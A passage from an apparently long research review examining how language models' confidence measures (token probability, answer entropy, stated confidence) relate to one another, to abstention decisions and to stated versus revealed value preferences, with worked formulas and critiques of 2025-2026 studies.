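A smaller test in the same paper seems to show that stated confidence agrees with token probability much more than with entropy. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 14B on the eight multiple-choice tasks with two prompts each. Confidence rose with the probability of the selected option in 15 of the 16 settings. Its relation to entropy was mostly weak, and in 11 settings confidence was higher where entropy was higher, contrary to what one would expect.

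However, the two comparisons used different confidence ratings. For token probability, the model rated the answer it had selected. For entropy, the researchers inserted each option into the prompt in turn, asked the model to rate it, and averaged the ratings. There is little reason to expect this average to track certainty. A model that is sure of A might rate A at 10 and B at 0, while an undecided model might rate both at 5. The average is 5 in either case.

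The yes-or-no tasks suggest that the difference came from the ratings. With two options, the probability of the more likely one fully determines the entropy, so switching from one measure to the other can't by itself turn a clear positive correlation into a negative one. Yet on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with token probability and −0.36 with low entropy. The test is better evidence that how the model is asked for its confidence matters than that entropy and token probability capture different kinds of certainty.

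### Three channels and three ways of asking

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared verbalized confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model answers. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on six sets of factual and mathematical questions, which gave 30 combinations of model and question set.

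Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the probe's output, with a rank correlation of 0.086. Sampling agreement and the probe agreed moderately in most combinations, partly because Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree. After they calibrated each signal separately for every combination, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this to differences in difficulty between the combinations, so the 0.83, like the 0.48 in the study of 30 models, is weak evidence that the measures agree on individual questions.

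Verbalized confidence did not even agree with itself. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers cost points. They had set a correlation of 0.60 in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as interchangeable. The actual values were:

- 0.126 between the number and the label
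- −0.069 between the number and the decision to answer or pass
- 0.247 between the label and the decision to answer or pass

Verbalized confidence was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and this lack of variation limits how strongly it can correlate with other measures. It also barely correlates with another version of itself, so we shouldn't expect it to correlate strongly with token probability or answer entropy.

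Sampling agreement was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But stated confidence looked better calibrated after adjustment, because its values stayed close to the overall share of correct answers. Values like these can be well calibrated even if they do little to show which answers are correct.

### Words of uncertainty

A model can also express confidence through hedges such as "perhaps" or "it is likely that". Even if it uses these words differently from a person, they could still be informative if each one matched a particular level of consistency. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets with correct answers. They sampled further replies to each question and gave a sentence a higher confidence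 score when fewer of these replies contradicted it. They averaged this score over all sentences containing the same hedge.

Within one dataset, a hedge's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. For sentences from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges also had similar averages, although the models' confidence in individual sentences covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

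In most models, the order of the hedges from least to most confident was fairly stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without unhedged sentences, the correlation between the datasets' orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall in Qwen3 1.7B. For many models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it contains.

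### The first token and the written answer

Token probability and sampled answers can also disagree when the answer is longer than one token. Researchers often read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first position of a reply, even if the model would normally begin with a sentence. Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.04 and "B" with 0.02. The first-token method gives a two-to-one preference for A. But if most replies that begin with "I" read "I would choose B", the sampled answers favour B.

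According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model wrote out. The mismatch was larger for models that were worse at following instructions. Written answers also changed less than first-token probabilities when the researchers reordered the options or altered the question, even when the probabilities had been corrected for bias.

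*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tested the method's assumption that a model will reply with only a permitted answer. The task was to choose a number, which has no correct answer. In the tuned conditions kept for the main comparison, the probability that a model would reply with only a valid number ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1. At 0.211, rescaling the numbers' probabilities to sum to 1 produces a distribution that describes only about a fifth of the model's replies. Survey researchers can detect this problem by reporting the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling.

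A very high first-token probability may reflect a habit of phrasing rather than certainty about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studied Gemma 4 31B on mathematics problems. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on one way of starting a reply, but it was correct almost as often when the researchers forced it to start with another likely token.

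Answers to value-laden questions similarly differ between formats. Du and colleagues compared a model's most common multiple-choice answer with the most common stance in its written replies, which were about five sentences long. The two matched on 57% to 69% of the scenarios but on only 10% to 30% of the portraits. Some written replies repeated the prompt without taking a stance, so not every mismatch is a reversal. Still, a probability read from the options may not describe the view a model expresses when it writes freely.

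### Why sound measures could disagree

The measures can correlate weakly even if none of them is faulty, because token probability concerns one answer, while entropy concerns all the answers to a question. If a model answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, the entropy is the same whichever answer it gives in a particular run. A model that reported its confidence accurately would give a high rating when it answered yes and a low one when it answered no. Averaging the ratings over all runs, as Du and colleagues do, would obscure this difference.

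Verbalized confidence may also refer to something other than how likely the model is to repeat its answer. A model that views two options as equal might choose each half the time and still report high confidence every time. A model can also give a confidence rating without making a choice. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 replies to moral dilemmas, all of which included a numerical confidence rating. Some of them laid out the arguments without picking an action, so their ratings could not be compared with the probability of a chosen option.

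A confidence rating could instead reflect how much people disagree about the question. Tuned models tend to concentrate their answers to an opinion question on one option, but *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that these models could describe how the public's answers are distributed. Their descriptions had less than half the error of distributions produced by sampling answers from simulated respondents. If this knowledge influences confidence ratings, a model may report doubt about a contested question that it answers the same way every time.

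Even two measures of the same thing will correlate weakly if one of them hardly varies. Suppose stated confidence and token probability correlate at 0.6 over a wide range of questions. On a narrower set, where the standard deviation of token probability is a quarter as large and stated confidence is equally noisy, the correlation falls to about 0.18. This effect is likely in tuned models, whose scores bunch near the ceiling on both measures. Estimating answer entropy from only a few samples per question adds further noise.

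Differences in scale and prompt also affect the measured agreement. Entropy does not fall in a straight line as a probability rises, so an ordinary correlation understates the agreement, but a rank correlation does not. The prompt for verbalized confidence asks for a rating alongside the answer, while token probabilities are read from the plain question. In the study of 30 models, removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged but slightly changed the base models' probabilities.

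### Do the factual results carry over to values?

The problems with confidence ratings on factual questions probably carry over to questions about values. Ratings bunch near the top of the scale, change with the wording of the request and differ between rating formats. These problems arise from how models produce ratings and don't depend on the question having a correct answer. Du and colleagues found the same bunching on value conflicts, where average confidence was between 0.69 and 0.80 in all four models, and their correlations were about as weak as those on factual questions.

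The stronger correlations on trivia, of up to 0.59, are less likely to hold for moral questions. On trivia, a model's familiarity with a subject can raise both its consistency and its stated confidence, which makes the two agree. But a model may know the euthanasia debate well and still be split on it. The weaker correlations on conversational questions also suggest that agreement declines as answers become less clear-cut.

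Ghosh and colleagues found that sampling agreement identified correct answers better than stated confidence did, but this advantage may not carry over to measuring a model's certainty about its values. A measure that agrees poorly with the others could still best predict what a model later does.

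## Whether a model's confidence guides its decision to answer or abstain

Even if the three measures of certainty agree poorly with one another, researchers can compare how well each predicts what a model does next. Several studies from 2026 test whether confidence guides a model's decision to answer or abstain. Unlike surveys of moral answers, these studies connect a measure of certainty to later behavior. All of them used factual questions, which limits what they show about values. But because factual questions have an answer key, researchers can check whether confidence predicts the decision only because it correlates with accuracy.

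### Rating an answer, then deciding whether to give it

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) collected a model's confidence rating and its decision to answer or abstain in separate calls. The model first answered a multiple-choice question. In a second call, it saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence, on either the ten-phrase scale or the 0-to-100 scale introduced earlier. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. In a third call, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. This prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

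GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B each responded to a set of general-knowledge questions and a set of science questions without reasoning first, which gave eight combinations of model and question set. The models abstained on 6% to 83% of the questions, and always more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one.

Kumaran compared the ratings with the token probability of the chosen option. He calibrated this probability by dividing the logits by a temperature that made confidence match accuracy on a separate set of questions. For each measure he then computed two AUROCs, one for telling committed answers from withheld ones and one for telling correct answers from wrong ones:

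gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Confidence as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on the science questions, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100.

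Verbalized confidence predicted whether a model would later answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the model was correct. Token probability predicted the two about equally well, and the gap between them was not reliably above zero. This pattern did not depend on the warning in the prompt. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on general knowledge fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for verbalized confidence was 0.16. The median gap was also 0.16 for four models that reasoned before answering, across sixteen combinations that included much harder questions.

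A large gap doesn't show that verbalized confidence predicts the decision better, because the gap is also large when a measure is poor at identifying correct answers. When Kumaran removed the overlap between verbalized confidence and token probability in the models that did not reason, the remainder of each predicted the decision about equally well. A researcher who wants to predict a model's behavior would do best to record both.

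### What the rating adds to token probability

Confidence can predict a model's decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness, even if the rating reflects only evidence about correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6. Confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, but some answers above 0.6 are wrong and some below it are right.

Kumaran therefore used a regression to predict each rating from the calibrated token probability and kept the residual. A positive residual means the model reported more confidence than the regression predicted. For confidence in words, the residual still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64 in the main text and 0.67 in the supplement, but it did not predict correctness (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that the rating could not explain still predicted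 both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence partly reflects "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer that is separate from the evidence for it. He argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the part of it that token probabilities don't explain would be noise and would not predict whether the model answers or abstains. But this holds only if the noise affects the rating alone. If the model bases its decision on the same noisy estimate, the noise will help predict the decision too. The analysis shows that the rating and the decision share something beyond the evidence in the token probabilities, but this could be either a disposition to commit or an error common to both judgments.

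The rating and the decision may be related partly because both follow a prompt that shows the model its previous answer, while the token probability comes from a prompt that does not. Even so, the result is encouraging for research on values, because a measure that predicted behavior only by tracking correctness would not work on questions without a correct answer.

### Does confidence cause the decision?

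Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models on a thousand general-knowledge questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. Its calibrated token probability from the first round predicted abstention best, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant information, or the question's subject and style. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

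Confidence explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention. GPT-4o was only 69.1% accurate on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Verbalized confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, although it was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern to its internal state, or subtracting it, while the model was working. The pattern was the average internal state on high-confidence questions minus the average on low-confidence ones. On new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered furthest toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered furthest toward high confidence.

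Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a change in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it looks, because they used the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain both to define high confidence and to measure the change in confidence. The model picks the most probable option, so that difference nearly determines its decision. The experiment shows that an internal pattern controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern represents confidence.

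Kumaran's steering experiment in Gemma 4 avoids this problem, since he derived the pattern from confidence ratings the model gave before any mention of abstaining. He also removed the part it shared with a corresponding pattern for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. The pattern specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence the decision, at least in this one model on 200 test questions.

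The decision also seems to form early. A simple classifier using Gemma 4's internal state just after its answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit to that answer, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. A classifier using the state at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, had an AUROC of 0.68 for predicting the decision.

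### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

In these experiments the cost of a mistake stayed the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied it with a test they call RiskEval. The prompt told a model that it would gain one point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and get zero for abstaining. If c is the chance that the answer is right, then:

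expected points from answering = c − λ × (1 − c)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence c is greater than λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, the model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and very hard expert questions. The models almost never abstained, and neither their stated confidence nor their abstention rate changed significantly as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100.

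The models' losses were large by their own estimates. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 0.51 on the expert questions. An answer with that confidence loses 4.4 points on average when the penalty is 10, while abstaining loses none. Only 19% of the model's decisions were optimal given its stated confidence. Instructing the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference in any of them.

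A penalty does not change the chance that an answer is right, so a good estimate of that chance should stay the same, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The failure is in the model's decisions about whether to answer, and the abstract is too harsh in also counting unchanging confidence as a failure.

### Whether the findings conflict

On one reading, confidence drives the decision to answer, and on the other, models ignore it. A simple model of the decision shows how both results can be true:

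log-odds of committing = k × (confidence − threshold)

The two-stage experiments test whether k is above zero, that is, whether a model is more likely to give an answer, rather than abstain, when its confidence is higher. RiskEval tests whether the threshold rises with the penalty. The table gives an invented example of three answers with confidence 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95.

| Penalty | Best threshold | Answers worth giving | Answers given with a fixed threshold of 0.6 |
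|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | all three | 0.70 and 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | all three | 0.70 and 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 and 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 | none | 0.70 and 0.95 |

Confidence perfectly predicts which questions the model with the fixed threshold will answer at every penalty, even though the penalty does not affect the model's decisions.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why abstention was so rare in RiskEval and so common in the other studies. A fixed threshold would have produced many abstentions on the expert questions. The threshold evidently depends on the wording of the task, since GPT-4o's abstention rate halved without the warning. RiskEval's prompt asked for the model's "best answer", its confidence and any decision to abstain in a single reply, which may favour answering, whereas Kumaran used a separate prompt for the decision. The studies also used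 different models and questions. Because the models in RiskEval abstained so rarely, its results provide little evidence about whether they would have abstained more often when less confident.

Models can adjust their threshold when a prompt states it. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given level, ranging from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, and its own confidence and the stated level influenced its decision about equally. It applied the instruction loosely. When its confidence was 80% and the stated level was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the same prompt. The researchers wrote twenty paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the 100% level.

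In RiskEval, by contrast, the models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. They may have failed to do so, or worked it out and not acted on it. Telling these explanations apart requires presenting the same stakes in different ways.

### Predicting decisions from reported probabilities

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this as part of a broader test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, each model gave three estimates of how likely the event was and made thirteen yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, all in response to separate prompts.

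Twelve of the decisions expressed four levels of stakes in three ways. For example, these three instructions call for the same choice:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%
- accept or decline a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not
- decide whether to screen, given that a missed case costs nine times as much as an unnecessary test

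Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came nearer to the correct threshold than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. Insensitivity to stakes is therefore not a fixed feature of language models. However, the instructed thresholds ran only from 5% to 33%, and none of the decisions involved withholding an answer. A model that follows these instructions well might still answer too often under RiskEval's larger penalties.

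The main purpose of the study was to test whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could account for all of a model's replies. Each decision had its own equation:

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of the hidden belief

b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. They estimated the belief from the three probability reports to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the reports. In the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly. A single numerical probability was nearly as useful as all the other replies together. In the weakest models, reports and decisions were much less closely connected.

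These links are much stronger than those between measures of confidence in a chosen answer. One likely reason is that the probability of kidney disease varies widely between patients, while confidence in a chosen answer tends to cluster near the top of the scale.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for one case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The reported probabilities also tended to predict decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A certainty rating from one conversation may therefore describe that conversation better than it describes the model in general.

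The study is also limited as a test of whether certainty strengthens the link between attitude and behaviour. A model that gives a patient a 70% chance of disease and recommends screening is acting on its belief, much as a person acts on an attitude. In the moderator equation, b₁ represents this direct effect of the attitude, and b₃ represents the extra effect of certainty. A single probability cannot separate the two effects. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers per case, but it predicted the replies no better.

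### From "correct" to "stand by it"

These designs need changes before they can measure certainty about values. Wang and colleagues note that confidence and abstention may work differently in tasks where the line between right and wrong answers is less clear.

Kumaran's experiment needs the fewest changes to apply to values. A model could say whether lying to spare a friend's feelings is acceptable, rate how sure it is that this is its view, and later decide whether to give that view to a user. The AUROC for the decision would still measure how well confidence predicts whether the model answers or abstains. The AUROC for correctness could be replaced by the stability test described earlier, which counts the answers that stay the same under a new wording. The residual analysis would still work with token probabilities averaged over both orders of the options. It would show whether stated certainty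 helps predict the decision after accounting for those probabilities.

Abstaining is harder to interpret on value-laden questions, because refusal training may have taught a model to stay neutral on some topics. It might withhold a firm view on euthanasia and give a weak one on table manners. Comparing questions within a topic would reduce this problem. Researchers could also remove the neutral option by letting the model switch to the opposite answer instead of abstaining.

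A model might also commit to any answer that a prompt presents as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models reported more confidence in answers labelled as their own. To check for this, researchers could present the opposite of the model's real answer as its own in half of the trials. If the model commits to the opposite answer just as readily, its decision is not evidence about its values.

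Researchers could adapt RiskEval's scoring to reward persistence instead of correctness. A model would gain one point if it keeps its answer after a counterargument, lose λ points if it changes its answer, and get zero if it declines to take part. The same threshold, λ / (1 + λ), would then apply to the probability that the model keeps its answer, which researchers can measure by repeating the challenge. The challenge should take place in a separate conversation that does not mention the points, since otherwise the model could earn the point by refusing to reconsider.

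Applying Smolin and Wilder's method to values would require a set of related decisions about one conflict, such as honesty against kindness. The method would represent the model's leaning between the two as a single hidden number. Adding a second number did not improve predictions on factual questions, but it might for values, because a model could lean only slightly towards honesty and do so very consistently. If it did, that would be evidence that the model's certainty is separate from its leaning.

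Even with these changes, deciding to give a user an answer is different from acting on that answer. A model could say that white lies are wrong and then write one into an email. Testing whether certainty affects how closely a model's actions match its stated values still requires giving the model a later choice about the same issue.

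## Whether strongly stated values predict choices in written dilemmas

The simplest way to present a model with a later choice is to describe a situation in which two values conflict and ask what it would do. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the values implied by such choices (revealed preferences) with the values that models endorse in the abstract (stated preferences). None directly tests whether choices follow stated values more closely when the model is more certain of them.

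### What a test of moderation requires

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about which of two values should come first, such as honesty or kindness, and rates how sure it is each time. It later faces a dilemma about each pair, in a separate conversation. The researcher then divides the items into two halves by certainty. In this invented example, the results are:

| Items | Choice matches stated value | Choice does not match | Match rate |
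|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Uncertain | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The moderator equation used for people applies here too, with the log-odds of the choice as the outcome:

log-odds of choosing the first value = b₀ + b₁ × stance + b₂ × certainty + b₃ × (stance × certainty)

Stance is 1 if the model said the first value takes priority and −1 if it said the opposite. Certainty is 1 for certain items and 0 for uncertain ones. If the dilemmas favour neither value overall, b₀ and b₂ are zero. The uncertain items then give b₁ = ln(60/40), about 0.4, and the certain items give b₁ + b₃ = ln(85/15), about 1.7. The interaction b₃ is therefore about 1.3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.0.

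About 50 items in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Detecting a difference between 70% and 65% with the same probability would take nearly 1,400 items in each group.

The result is harder to interpret if the researcher measures certainty by the probability of one of two options. Suppose the model gave its preferred value a probability of 0.85 on the certain items and 0.60 on the uncertain ones, and then chose that value in the dilemmas with the same probabilities. The match rates would again be 85% and 60%, but only because the model leaned more strongly toward its preferred value on the certain items. If the regression uses the stated log-odds as the attitude, the log-odds of the choice equal the stated log-odds on every item, so b₃ is zero.

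A researcher could distinguish certainty from a stronger leaning by comparing two pairs of values that both have an average probability of 0.85, one whose probability barely changes with the wording and one whose probability changes a lot. Even then, the probabilities may not reflect a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster treat stability as something to test, because the way a model computes probabilities doesn't guarantee it.

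### Letting models decline to rank two values

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. It studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. To find each model's stated preferences, the researchers asked it 1,200 questions, which compared every pair of values in both orders and five wordings. They then ranked the values by how often the model chose each one.

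To measure revealed preferences, the researchers gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset by Chiu and colleagues. Each dilemma casts the model as an AI system in a difficult position, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, and offers two possible actions. A language model had labelled the values behind each action. When a model chose an action, the values behind it scored a win and the values behind the other action a loss. The researchers used Elo, a rating system used in chess, to turn these results into a second ranking. They then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

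They varied whether a model could give a neutral answer, either "equal preference" or "depends":

- When models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models. It was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- When models could be neutral about the values but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose markedly across models, and reached about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- When models could be neutral in both parts, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

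When comparing values, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers almost every time. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings.

### How far this counts as moderation

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is what one would expect if certainty moderated the link between stated values and choices. When the model answers neutrally, it does not commit to a preference. Excluding those comparisons leaves a ranking based on preferences the model stated when it could have answered neutrally, and this ranking predicted its forced choices better. Mahajan and colleagues similarly attribute the improvement to removing weak comparisons.

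However, they compared whole rankings rather than individual items, so their analysis does not show whether a model followed its stated preference more often in dilemmas between values it had ranked decisively than between values it had called equal. Because they left out neutral answers, a value's rank also does not reflect how often the model expressed a preference about it. If a model expresses a preference about creativity only once, and favours it, creativity has a win rate of 100%, the same as a value that won all forty of its comparisons.

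Correlations between rankings of 16 values are also imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.2 is statistically compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.6, and a measured correlation of 0.7 with one from about 0.3 to 0.9. The rise across many models is therefore better evidence than the figures for Llama 3.1 405B.

The models answered at a temperature of 0, so even a very weak preference would produce the same answer each time. Mahajan and colleagues say this setting makes the rankings stable and shows the models' genuine tendencies, but it also hides how strong each preference is. The only sign of certainty in a single reply is whether the model picked a side. This measure is crude, and refusal training can influence it. A model may also answer "depends" because it has a settled view that neither value should always come first.

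The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the rise. The original procedure by Chiu and colleagues included questions such as which of two values is "more important to uphold". The new questions are all about which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to the choice in a dilemma. If the forced-choice baseline used the older questions, some of the improvement could come from this closer match.

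The correlation fell when models could be neutral in both parts, which is hard to reconcile with the moderation account. If certainty strengthens the link between stated values and choices, the choices a model makes despite having a neutral option should follow its stated values especially well. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of remaining choices. They excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just below that limit would have made only about 30 choices in 3,000 dilemmas, too few to rank 16 values.

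That explanation is plausible, and a researcher could easily check it by drawing a random sample of a model's forced choices, equal in number to the choices it made when it could be neutral, and computing the correlation again. If the correlation in the sample were just as low, the lack of data would explain the fall. If it were higher, the dilemmas on which models pick a side when they could be neutral would have to differ in some other way. For instance, a model may pick a side mainly when one action is plainly harmful, whichever values the labels assign to that action.

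Another experiment in the same study casts doubt on the labels for which values each action served. The researchers put each model's own stated ranking in its system message and told it always to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. A few models, including Gemma 3 4B, then followed their rankings slightly better, but many, including all the Claude models, followed them less well. Either the models did not follow the instruction, or they disagreed with the labels. In the second case, a model could act perfectly on its values and still have a low correlation.

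Mahajan and colleagues have published the models' replies, so a researcher could test individual items. Each pair of values has ten replies, from five wordings in two orders. For each pair, the researcher could find the dilemmas that set the two values against each other, then check whether a model's choices match its stated preference more often when all ten replies are identical than when they are mixed. The forced-choice replies would supply the stated preference where a model was otherwise neutral. Many dilemmas involve several values on each side, so the researcher would have to start with those that have only one or two.

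### Probabilities and ratings of actions

A study by Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, used answer probabilities instead of a single pick. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life. They estimated the probability of each answer in three ways:

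- The token method reads the probabilities of the option labels at the start of the reply.
- The text method samples ten replies at a temperature of 1 and counts the options. A reply with no valid option counts as a fraction of a vote for every option.
- The sequence method scores the whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model.

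Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in a text. The sequence method therefore gives each option a score equal to that mean, then rescales the scores to sum to 1:

p(option) = (1 / perplexity of the option) / Σ (1 / perplexity), summed over all options

This method changed least when the prompt changed, but it can also make a model look less certain than it is. Once a model has produced "A", it can usually copy the rest of the option from the question with near certainty. Suppose each option has four tokens. The first has a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the other three each have a probability of 1. The geometric means of the token probabilities are 0.97 and 0.56, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37. The entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.95 bits, as it would at a temperature of 4. Flatter probabilities also move less when the prompt changes, so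 part of the method's stability may come from the formula.

To test whether the answers predicted views about actions, Shen, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write ten everyday scenarios for each question, each with two actions, one for each end of the answer scale. In one scenario, a character's spouse suggests that her elderly parents move in with them, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. Models rated each action separately, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the probability that the model had given to the corresponding end of the scale.

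The correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4 in most cases, whichever method they used. In some of the smaller models, they were negative or could have been due to chance. The text method reached about 0.4 for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but had no consistent advantage. For two of the larger models, the researchers also corrected the probabilities for a bias towards particular option labels:

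| Model | Method | Original correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sequence | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Token | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sequence | 0.36 | 0.39 |

If the value and the action were each a choice between two options, with each option chosen half the time, a correlation of 0.40 would mean that they matched 70% of the time. This correlation is close to the average of 0.38 that Kraus found between people's attitudes and behaviour. However, the comparison favours the models, because they only rated descriptions of actions, and attitudes should predict ratings better than they predict behaviour.

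The design may still understate the link. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo required every action to be appropriate and ethical, so a model could reasonably rate both actions in a scenario highly. If it rates one action 8 and the other 7, the difference between the ratings shows which it prefers, but either rating alone shows very little. Unstable answers would also weaken the correlation. With the token method, the preferred answer differed between prompt styles 60% of the time for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 14% of the time for Qwen2.5 72B.

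These correlations combine the model's stance with how strongly it leans, so they cannot show whether certainty has an effect of its own. A researcher could first repeat the analysis using only the preferred answer, without its probability. If the correlation stayed the same, the size of the probability would add nothing to the prediction. If it fell, including the probability would have improved the prediction, and the researcher could then ask whether that improvement came from certainty or from a stronger leaning.

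### Agreement with a value and the choice of an action

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) has far more items. It combines 56 values with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work or religion, for a total of 7,392 items. Seven models rated their agreement with each value in each setting, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Both tasks used the same settings, so the choices can be compared more directly with these ratings than with a general ranking of values.

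Between 14% and 19% of the choices contradicted the stated value, depending on the model. The paper's main measure makes the gap look larger. It is an F1 score, which in this case ignores every item on which the model agreed with the value and chose the action expressing it:

F1 = 2 × (rejected in both tasks) / (2 × (rejected in both tasks) + mismatches)

The scores averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, the highest, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lowest. Combined with the counts of mismatches, they imply approximately these match rates:

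| Model | All items | When it agreed with the value | When it disagreed with the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 99% | 10% |

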